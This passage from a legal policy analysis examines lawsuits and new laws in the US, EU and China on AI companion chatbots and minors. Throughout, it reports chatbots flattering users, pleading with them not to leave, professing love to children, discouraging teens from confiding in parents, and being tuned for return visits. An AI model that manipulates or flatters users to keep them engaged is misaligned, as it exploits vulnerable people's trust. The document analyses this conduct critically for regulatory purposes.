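A second case with the same name concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. A trial judge had blocked the entire act, reasoning that a company must examine its content to know whether children are likely to use its service. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (March 2026). Audience data can be enough to bring a company under the act, and the act could apply to ride-hailing or payment apps as well as publishers.

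Judges in Arkansas, Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas and Utah had reached the opposite conclusion about laws aimed at social media, often because those laws singled out services used for social interaction. That reasoning is a problem for companion laws such as California's SB 243, which defines a companion partly by its ability to meet social needs. A challenger could argue that this definition singles out speech by its purpose. A law covering every chatbot that many children use would be easier to defend on this point.

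The appeals judges kept the block on the act's limits on data use and dark patterns because both relied on vague terms. For example, the act barred companies from using children's data in ways "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing, but didn't specify whether that included lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. A company with millions of young users might also be liable because of one child's reaction.

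Adam's Law partly avoids that last problem with its "reasonable child" test. Courts would be more likely to strike down a rule that depended on each child's reaction, so legislators who want to protect unusually vulnerable children should name specific harms, such as repeated loss of sleep.

SB 976 survived a vagueness challenge because it defines an "addictive feed" by how the software selects posts, without relying on the word "addictive".

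| Provision | Position after the appeals rulings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 976, limits on personalised feeds | Not blocked | NetChoice did not show which feeds were expressive |
| SB 976, hidden like counts | Blocked | Restricts a particular message |
| SB 976, private accounts by default | Not blocked | Applies whatever the message |
| SB 976, limits on notifications | Blocked by the trial judge | California did not appeal |
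| SB 976, age checks from 2027 | Undecided | No regulations yet to challenge |
| Design code, risk reports | Blocked in 2024 | Companies had to give opinions on harmful content |
| Design code, limits on data use and dark patterns | Blocked | Vague |
| Design code, age estimation | Sent back to the trial judge | Too little evidence about its effects |

Both sides claimed victory in the 2026 ruling. NetChoice stresses that five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the act, stresses in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) that parts of the act can take effect. Those parts may not take effect soon, since California agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the litigation and could do so again, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out.

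### Age checks after Paxton

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) gave states more freedom to require age checks. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires many pornography sites to verify that users are adults. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, that a state may check ages to keep it from them, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

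The reasoning fits companions that offer sexual role-play fairly well but fits those that offer friendship badly, because a 15-year-old has a right to read affectionate messages. A state that wanted to bar minors from all companions would need another argument, perhaps that it was regulating a product.

A weaker requirement may be easier to defend. California's design code lets a company skip age estimation if it gives every user the protections meant for children. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider how much this option reduces any burden on speech. Adam's Law offers companies a similar choice, but its protections for children include limits on what the chatbot may say, so a company that treated everyone as a child would also restrict what its chatbot says to adults.

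### Negligence, defect and failure to warn

People who have been harmed don't need a new statute to sue. They can use three older kinds of claim.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and thereby causing harm. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

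Suppose an app sends late-night messages to 100,000 children. Each year the messages seriously harm one child in 20,000, and each injury costs $1 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year. If holding the messages until morning would cost the company $300,000, it should hold them. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but they weigh the same considerations.

A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous. Courts in many states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits when a safer design was feasible. In some states the company can be liable even if it was careful.

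Evidence of a safer design should be easier to find for companions than for many products. Flourish, the wellness app in the farewell audit, produced no manipulative replies. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it restored an earlier version. Any company that runs A/B tests also has alternative designs to compare.

Failure to warn means the company knew or should have known of a risk and didn't adequately warn users about it. The claimant normally has to show that a warning would have made a difference, for example because a parent would have deleted the app.

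All three claims require proof that the product helped cause the user's injury. Jurors decide what happened to one user, so the disputed research on average effects matters less here than in a debate about legislation. It still matters somewhat, because both sides call experts to testify about whether such an injury is plausible.

### The Section 230 shield

Section 230 protects an online service when a claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, the person it harms can sue the user but usually not the website.

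Claims about a product's design can avoid Section 230 immunity. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a car crash argued that a Snapchat filter showing the user's speed encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because it concerned a feature that Snap had built and did not depend on what users posted.

A companion provider has a weaker case for protection than a social network, because its own model writes the replies. The provider could argue that the user's prompts or a user-made character shaped the harmful reply. That argument might have some force for a possessive character that another user wrote, but little for ChatGPT's default personality.

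Providers that claim their output is protected speech also risk undermining their Section 230 defence. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a 10-year-old's death, another appeals court relied on *Moody* to reason that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. A companion provider that argues its model's replies are its own speech can hardly also claim that someone else provided them.

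### Meta and YouTube on trial

The design theory had its first major jury trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., argued that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. To avoid Section 230, her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. YouTube replied that it was not a social media platform.

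In March the jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). It also found that they had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

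Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but thousands of people have brought similar claims. As an illustration, the same award in each of 5,000 cases would total $30 billion, though many claimants would lose or receive less.

Internal documents help such claims by showing what a company knew. Filings in related federal litigation, unsealed in November 2025, quote a Meta researcher who called Instagram a drug and a colleague who replied that they were "basically pushers". This joke is weak evidence of harm, but the filings also describe a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. Lawyers suing OpenAI would presumably want the reported staff warning that the version called "HH" was too sycophantic.

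New Mexico's attorney general instead sued Meta under consumer protection law and for public nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, or $375 million. In August a judge found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep users engaged, and that these features had contributed to depression, self-harm and other problems. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

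The two New Mexico awards total $942 million. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compares this with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. At that rate, the company earned the sum in less than six days, and investors seemed unconcerned.

Later that month, one week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 48 states for up to $18 billion over ten years. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* that the deal needs court approval and excludes New Mexico and Florida. It doesn't end claims by individuals and school districts. Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*.

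The settlement includes default time limits and disables features such as like counts. California's legislature could not impose the rule on like counts, but its attorney general helped obtain a similar change by agreement. A company can consent to restrictions that a state could not lawfully force on it. But nobody outside the negotiations votes on the terms, and they bind only one company.

### Garcia and the January settlements

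In 2024, Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that stage to treat the words a language model strings together as speech. The defendants had relied on comparisons with video games and social media and, in her view, had not explained why such words are speech.

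Conway also allowed the product liability claims, but only insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. A claim about a missing age check clearly concerns a defect in the app. A claim about a character that professes love concerns both the app and the ideas expressed in it, because Garcia complained of a human-like design, and that design consisted largely of what the character wrote.

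The ruling is often cited for more than it decided. Conway is a trial judge, so other courts need not follow her. She was also ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the case on undisclosed terms. They settled other families' suits too. The settlements compensated the families sooner and spared them a trial, but no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

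That same month, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). The suit relies on laws about data privacy and unfair or deceptive practices, so the court may not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence, design defect and failure to warn. They allege that the company rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and designed the model to foster dependence through features such as memory and constant agreement. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

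OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had earlier risk factors, and that he broke its terms of use. Even if ChatGPT often gave the right advice, jurors could conclude that it should have stopped the conversation. They could also accept every allegation about the design but decide that the design did not cause his death.

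The monitoring claim is probably the easiest to present as a design defect, because it concerns a safeguard that the company could have connected to a warning it already had. The claim about constant agreement is harder to present that way because it requires jurors to read and judge the replies.

On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They seek penalties, damages and changes to the product. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt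 kids and lied to adults* (2026).

OpenAI replies that it has parental controls, break reminders and safeguards for teenagers. It says nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are weak evidence about the few users at greatest risk.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and that seven of the eight now suing OpenAI are Republicans. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and dozens of private claimants have also sued.

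The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. This claim avoids the dispute over design and speech because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. The states can compare what OpenAI promised with what it knew, without proving that any reply was defective. Such claims can be expensive. In October, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate case for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). But a company can respond to a deception claim by promising less, without changing the companion.

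### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits.

The agency issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking. They could still produce evidence that private claimants struggle to get, particularly on whether companies choose models based on how often users return. The agency's earlier study of social media and video services took nearly four years from orders to report. A similar delay here would mean a report in 2029, when the models it covers would probably no longer be in use.

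### When the design consists of words

One way to apply the distinction to a companion is to imagine changing its words while leaving the rest of the product alone. If the complaint still makes sense, it is probably about design. A child's complaint that an app has no age check is the same whether the character is a pirate or a girlfriend. But if someone objects that a companion threatened to harm itself, removing the threat removes the complaint, so it is probably about speech.

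| Complaint about a companion | Can a court judge it without reading the replies? | Closest ruling or case so far |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | Yes | Design code's age estimation, sent back |
| Memory on by default for children | Yes | Private accounts by default, not blocked |
| Messages that arrive at midnight | Yes, if only the timing matters | SB 976's limits on notifications, blocked |
| No response when a monitoring system flags a suicidal user | Mostly | *Raine*, undecided |
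| Choosing replies by whether users return | Mostly, from company records | Algorithms that only follow users' behaviour, left open in *Moody* |
| Pleas to stay | No | Hidden like counts, blocked |
| Declarations of love to a child | No | *Garcia*, settled |

The complaints at the bottom are closest to what makes companions distinctive. If courts protected all generated text and allowed only the claims at the top, a company that checked ages and turned off memory could still let its companion plead with users and declare love for them.

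Those who consider model output protected speech argue that people have a right to receive information and ideas, and that a poem doesn't lose its value because software wrote it. They also argue that developers make expressive choices when they write a character's instructions, select training examples and decide what the model should refuse. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected violent video games, even though the player and the software produce each scene together. If generated text had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

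On the other side, nobody at the company chooses a particular reply or sees it before the user does. The Ninth Circuit called AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own", citing a justice's remark that even programmers don't really understand why their models decide as they do. A companion selected for how well it brings users back resembles the algorithms whose First Amendment status *Moody* left undecided, because its replies reflect what keeps users coming back more than anything the company wants to tell them.

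In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. In a single conversation, an AI companion can be like the book when it discusses philosophy and more like the chart when a frightened user relies on it to decide what to do next.

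So a single answer for all generated text would probably be a mistake. The fear about the governor is a good reason to apply strict scrutiny when a law singles out topics or opinions, but a much weaker reason to protect the choice to train a model on children's return visits. A state could ban that training without mentioning any topic, and the company could still choose what its companion says.

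A rule on training inevitably changes a companion's replies, so companies can object that it regulates speech indirectly. A minimum wage also affects speech indirectly, by changing what a newspaper can afford to print, but newspapers still have to pay it. A law that bans only training companions to be affectionate is a harder case. It regulates the training process but applies only to training that produces a particular message, so courts would have good reason to treat it the same way as the rule on like counts.

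Claimants can use the same approach. The good-night plea serves them better as evidence than as the basis of a claim, because arguing that the sentence itself was unlawful invites a First Amendment defence. A lawyer can instead argue that the company was negligent in selecting replies that bring users back, and show the jury the plea as evidence of what that process produced. A court order could then require changes to the selection process without listing forbidden words. This works only if the claimant can obtain the training and release records.

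A model bill from the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay would classify chatbots as products, and lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont have introduced versions of it. Such a law would help claimants bring product liability claims, but it could not settle the constitutional question, because a legislature can't remove First Amendment protection from speech by calling it a product.

### Lawsuits against companions and the four questions

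Liability has the widest reach of any approach so far. A negligence claim needs no statutory definition of a companion, and adults and users of assistants can bring one. But lawyers prefer defendants with money, so a small app with no assets may never face a suit. Few people would spend years in court over lost friends or sleep, so most providers whose users suffer these harms will not be sued by them either. States can sue over these widespread but less severe harms.

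Companies have changed their products under pressure from lawsuits, often before any verdict. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors while families were suing it, and OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raines' complaint. Both companies also faced new laws and bad publicity, so the lawsuits probably explain only part of the change. Compliance is easiest to check when a settlement lists specific features, as Meta's does.

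Nobody has shown that these cases reduced harm. The Los Angeles verdict compensates one woman, and New Mexico's money will pay for treatment, which may help young people even if the apps stay the same. Liability could also make companies too cautious. A provider afraid of being sued might end every conversation that mentions suicide, including some in which the chatbot was keeping a person safe until help arrived.

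It is uncertain whether the statutes and verdicts will last. The appeals in Los Angeles could decide whether Section 230 bars claims about autoplay and similar features, and a loss for Kaley would weaken thousands of other cases. For AI companions, Section 230 is a smaller risk than it is for social media, but the First Amendment is a larger one. A December 2025 executive order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, although ordinary negligence claims are probably less exposed than new statutes.

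Vagueness may be the more immediate danger for those statutes. New York's new companion law prohibits a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with children. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who finds several of the categories broad or undefined and asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The Ninth Circuit asked California much the same question about hurt feelings, and blocked the provisions when the state had no clear answer.

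## Rules on simulated relationships

New York's new law prohibits chatbots from acting like a friend to anyone under 18. The laws on social media feeds and games offer no close precedent for this. Video games have long had characters who flirt with players or plead for their help, but the rules on games dealt with payments, odds and hours of play.

### How the laws define a simulated relationship

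In a simulated relationship, software produces the signs of a personal bond, such as affection, concern or shared memories, with no person behind them. New York, the EU and China each define the term differently.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (S9051B, 2026) applies to individual outputs, covering any "stating or implying" that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user. The EU's proposed KIDS Act is based on likely effect, and covers relationships simulated in ways that tend to make children emotionally dependent. China's measures apply to a type of service, namely AI that imitates a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction.

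If an AI companion writes "I missed you today" to a 16-year-old, that one message could break the law in New York. In the EU, the provider could argue that a single message doesn't make anyone dependent. In China, providers may not offer virtual boyfriends to minors, but the message would be lawful from some other characters.

### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers generative AI that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul presented it as building on the SAFE for Kids Act, the state's law on addictive feeds. But most of the new law's twelve clauses have little to do with feeds.

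| Clause | What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Closest earlier rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Notices that a chatbot is an AI |
| b | State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or act as an authority figure | None |
| c | Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals | None |
| d | Flatter the user or be sycophantic | None |
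| e | Raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt | None |
| f | Use health or personal information from an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago | Data minimisation in design codes |
| g | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Consumer law on deception |
| h | Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general lists | None |
| i | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Online safety rules on harmful content |
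| j | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | None |
| k | Let engagement override its safety guardrails | None |
| l | Produce sexually explicit material | Age limits on pornography |

Clause (k) is the only one that mentions engagement, but it bars a company just from overriding its own guardrails to increase engagement. It therefore does little to restrict a company with few guardrails.

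Clause (e) brings the law close to banning companions for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that studies data protection, notes that New York's 2025 companion law used unsolicited emotional questions to define an AI companion. Brinsa (2026) explains in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the state listed the same behaviour as unsafe a year later.

Companies may not offer these features to anyone until they have checked that the person is an adult, so unverified adults get the same chatbot as minors. A user's own declaration is enough to establish that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. The company must offer at least two ways to check, including one that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

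The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An earlier version also let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50 (2026), but the final text leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

The law defines an unsafe feature as one that produces a listed output "at any point" in an interaction. FPF notes that this leaves it unclear whether one unexpected reply is enough to make a feature unsafe. Suppose a chatbot has 500,000 conversations a day with minors in New York and claims to have feelings in one of every 100,000. If each of those five daily claims counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $46 million a year, even though the chatbot followed the rule in 99.999% of conversations. A company could argue that a rare error isn't a "design feature", and a court may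 well agree, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

### Article 14 of the KIDS Act

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors under the KIDS Act, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). Article 14(1)(a) is narrower than her description because it prohibits simulating a relationship only in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh reads it as allowing companionship itself.

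The word "likely" could apply to a particular child or to a companion's users as a group. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking chatbot produced roughly one more early sign of dependence for every 23 adults than a relationship-avoiding one. A chatbot with that record passes easily if the test is whether a particular child will probably become dependent, but almost every companion fails if the test is whether some children among a million users probably will. The second reading protects children better, but it would come close to the ban that the drafters seem to have avoided.

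The rest of Article 14 is based more on earlier law. Providers would have to assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, as under a duty of care. A social network, video platform or game with a built-in chatbot could not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and would have to make opting out easy. These rules resemble the defaults in design codes, although a limit on memory in Article 14(1)(b) goes further.

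Roeingh notes that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from monitoring after launch. A small enterprise in the EU has fewer than 50 employees and up to €10 million in turnover or assets, but a company that small can run a companion app with a very large audience. Dependence may take months to develop, so monitoring is the duty most likely to detect it.

The proposal sets a minimum age for social media but none for chatbots. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions whether this fits how children use them. She describes a June 2026 survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents, in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI confided in it. A minimum age would be easier to explain to parents than a rule about likely dependence, but it would also stop the other 86% from using chatbots for other purposes.

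### China's measures on human-like AI

China published the final text of its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The December 2025 draft covered any service that imitates human traits and interacts with people emotionally. The final text requires the emotional interaction to be continuing, so a chatbot that consoles a user once over a failed exam is probably outside the rules. It also excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

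The table follows the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text.

| Article | Rule | Who it protects | Closest earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No excessive pandering that causes dependence and damages real relationships | Everyone | None |
| 10 | No making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service | Everyone | None |
| 13 | Contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is clearly at risk | Everyone | None |
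| 14 | No virtual partners or relatives | Minors | None |
| 14 | Parental consent for other human-like services | Under-14s | Parental consent for children's data |
| 14 | A minors' mode with time limits and spending controls | Minors | Playtime limits for games |
| 18 | A reminder after every two hours of continuous use | Everyone | Anti-addiction rules for games |
| 19 | Stop promptly when a user asks to leave | Everyone | Rules against obstructing cancellation |

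Article 10 comes closest to regulating engagement optimization directly, because it concerns what the provider intends. It could apply to a company that selected models because they kept lonely people from seeing friends. It probably wouldn't apply to one that selected models by how often users returned, since that company could say dependence was a side effect. Article 8 might apply in that case because it covers the dependence itself, although a regulator would have to show that real relationships had suffered.

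Article 19 is the clearest of the new rules. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and must not prolong the interaction to stop them from leaving. This would prohibit the "before you go" replies that De Freitas and colleagues found so effective at keeping users in the conversation. Regulators could test compliance with a script, without having to decide how much affection is too much. The rule may be too rigid in an emergency, but Article 13 separately requires providers to intervene when a user's life is clearly in danger.

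The measures seem enforceable despite their low fines. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest fine at about $30,000, only slightly more than New York's maximum for one violation. But providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have submitted the assessment, and can remove apps that break the rules. Regulators can also order a provider to shut the service down.

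Other countries have good reason not to copy all of the measures. Article 8 also bans content that goes against "socialist core values", so inspectors look for dissent as well as dependence. The duty to contact someone in an emergency gives providers a reason to monitor intimate conversations closely. That may save lives, but a gay teenager whose parents don't know might stop confiding in anyone.

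### Twelve American companion laws

Before S9051B, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

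| Question | Usual answer | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots are covered? | Human-like ones that sustain a relationship across conversations | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any that simulate human conversation |
| When do the rules for minors apply? | When the company knows or should know that it is dealing with a minor | Two states (Colorado and Georgia) also require reasonable efforts to estimate age; New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's have no special rules for minors |
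| What must the company do for minors? | Take reasonable measures against listed harms | Connecticut prohibits offering chatbots that are capable of those harms |
| What must it do for users of any age? | Say that the chatbot is an AI, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human |

Georgia's duty to estimate age is narrower than Colorado's because it applies only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features. A company whose companion offers a 12-year-old affection but no sexual content might therefore have little duty to find out the child's age. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* argues that sexual content was never the core of the harm, citing British product-safety guidance for schools that warns against systems that imply emotions or try to cultivate personal relationships.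 The evidence on attachment supports that view, since the warmth in the main trials wasn't sexual.

Most of the twelve laws require reasonable measures, which a company has probably taken if it tests its chatbot and fixes the problems it finds, even if it misses some. Connecticut instead prohibits offering a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, such as providing mental health services outside narrow exceptions. Developers know that a determined user can get a language model to produce almost any sentence. Read literally, Connecticut's test could therefore prohibit offering any general-purpose chatbot to minors.

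A court would probably read the test more narrowly, perhaps as covering only the harms a chatbot produces in ordinary use. Even that reading would give companies a strong incentive to test unusual conversations. But a cautious company might exclude everyone under 18 in Connecticut, and children would then also lose chatbots that could have helped them.

Colorado may reduce this kind of uncertainty before its act takes effect. Its attorney general proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expect the rules may shape enforcement. The most useful rule would specify which methods of estimating age are "commercially reasonable" and what error rate the state will accept.

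S9051B adds the protection for minors that New York's 2025 law lacked, but it doesn't include the defence of reasonable measures that most of the other states allow, so a company that followed a good process may still be held responsible for a chatbot's bad reply. Brinsa contrasts S9051B with California's Adam's Law, which lets a company point to its assessments and audits.

### What a chatbot should remember

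Memory makes a companion seem to know its user. Roeingh gives the example of one that recalls yesterday's argument, a favourite song or a recurring fear. The KIDS Act's explanatory recitals add that persistent memory collects sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns. Erasing a chatbot's memory each day should make it harder to get attached to, but would also remove the information it most needs.

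Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been thinking about suicide, and on Tuesday asks it who could take her dog if she weren't around. If the chatbot can use Monday's conversation, it can recognise the question as a possible warning sign and ask whether she is safe, but otherwise it may give her a list of animal shelters.

New York's clause (f) prohibits the company from using Monday's disclosure, because 18 hours have passed, which exceeds the twelve-hour limit, and the clause has no safety exception. The limit may not matter, since the clause also covers anything from an earlier session. The company may store the conversation, but it may not use it when the chatbot answers her.

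S9051B says that it doesn't override New York's 2025 law, which requires providers to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The company could argue that remembering Monday is part of detection. A court might answer that a chatbot can look for suicidal thoughts in each conversation separately, so the two laws don't conflict. The company could also put her in touch with a person on Monday night, because clause (f) restricts only what the chatbot does while talking to her.

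FPF gives a more ordinary example, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use that earlier message to warn the child. This is in some ways more troubling than the first example, because no crisis protocol would catch it.

Article 14(1)(b) of the KIDS Act handles both cases better. By default, it would bar a chatbot from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations except where necessary for safety. Software will still have to decide what counts as safety across millions of conversations.

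A service might have a million young users, 2,000 of whom mention suicidal thoughts on a given evening. If its software recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would save 1,800 real disclosures, discard 200, and create about 10,000 mistaken records. About 85% of the children with a record of suicidal thoughts would never have expressed any. Making the software stricter about what it flags would reduce the mistakes, but it would also discard more of the real disclosures.

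The safety exception could also bring back the feature the rule limits. A provider might claim that it needs everything about a child's mood for safety, and mood is what makes a companion's memory feel intimate. The companion could then say "I remember you were lonely yesterday" either to check on the child's safety or to keep the child engaged.

Legislators could deal with this by limiting both what goes into a chatbot's safety record and how the chatbot uses it. The record could hold allergies, medical warnings and signs of danger. The chatbot could use it to warn the child, ask whether she is safe or offer help from a person, but not to open a conversation or show affection. The provider would delete mistaken entries on request and all entries after a fixed period. An auditor could make a disclosure through a test account and check how the chatbot used it the next day.

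The evidence for strict limits on memory is thin, since memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Forgetting can also do harm outside emergencies, such as when a bereaved child has to explain again that her father has died. Turning memory off by default, with a narrow safety record, would address both concerns. New York's attorney general could try to add the exception by regulation, but her power is limited to carrying out the act, so an amendment would be safer.

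### A comforting reply, a pirate and a homework assistant

A 13-year-old tells a chatbot that her friends left her out at lunch. It could reply, "That sounds painful. Is there anyone you'd like to sit with tomorrow?" This reply should be lawful everywhere, because the sympathy responds to something she raised and the question directs her towards other people. But if the chatbot asked the next morning how she was feeling, New York's clauses (e) and (f) could both apply.

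The chatbot could instead reply, "I hate seeing you hurt. I would never leave you out." It would then be claiming a feeling and implying a relationship, which New York prohibits. One such reply probably wouldn't breach the KIDS Act, but a chatbot that answered this way every night might. New York's rule is much easier to apply here, and most parents would probably prefer the first reply.

FPF gives a harder test case, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The chatbot is claiming an emotion, and the remark could count as flattery, yet a school counsellor might say the same thing to help a child disclose abuse. A company can avoid the problem by having the chatbot say "Telling someone was a good decision", which is less warm but still encouraging.

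New York's wording is less suited to role-play. Clause (a) covers outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human or alive. That includes a chatbot playing a pirate captain in an adventure story or Marie Curie for a history class. Nobody in the class would be deceived, but clause (a) doesn't require deception, which clause (g) covers separately.

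The KIDS Act would allow the pirate character unless his behaviour was likely to make children dependent. China's rules would also allow him, but would require a parent's consent if the child is under 14 and the game involves continuing emotional interaction. Neither would make it easy to offer a 14-year-old a simulated boyfriend. This is a better result than New York's, and New York's legislators could reach it by limiting clause (a) to claims that a child might believe or that express attachment to the child.

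Homework assistants would have difficulty mainly because the rules could cover incidental language. "Great question" could be flattery, "I think your second paragraph is stronger" could be a personal opinion, and "as your tutor" could imply a professional relationship. If a student mentions that he has dyslexia, clause (f) stops the assistant from adapting its explanations the next day. New York exempts software that provides only research or technical assistance and can't respond on other topics. A chatbot limited to algebra might qualify, but ChatGPT would not.

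The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a New York business group's memo opposing an earlier version of the bill, warned that the bill would also cover educational and general-purpose tools. It exaggerated when it said the bill would effectively ban minors from using them, because a company can build an assistant that explains fractions without flattering the user. But the concern about dyslexia is real. China avoids that problem by excluding education from its rules, but this leaves a different gap, because a tutoring app could gradually become a confidant. The exclusion stops applying once the emotional interaction is sustained, so regulators would have to notice the change.

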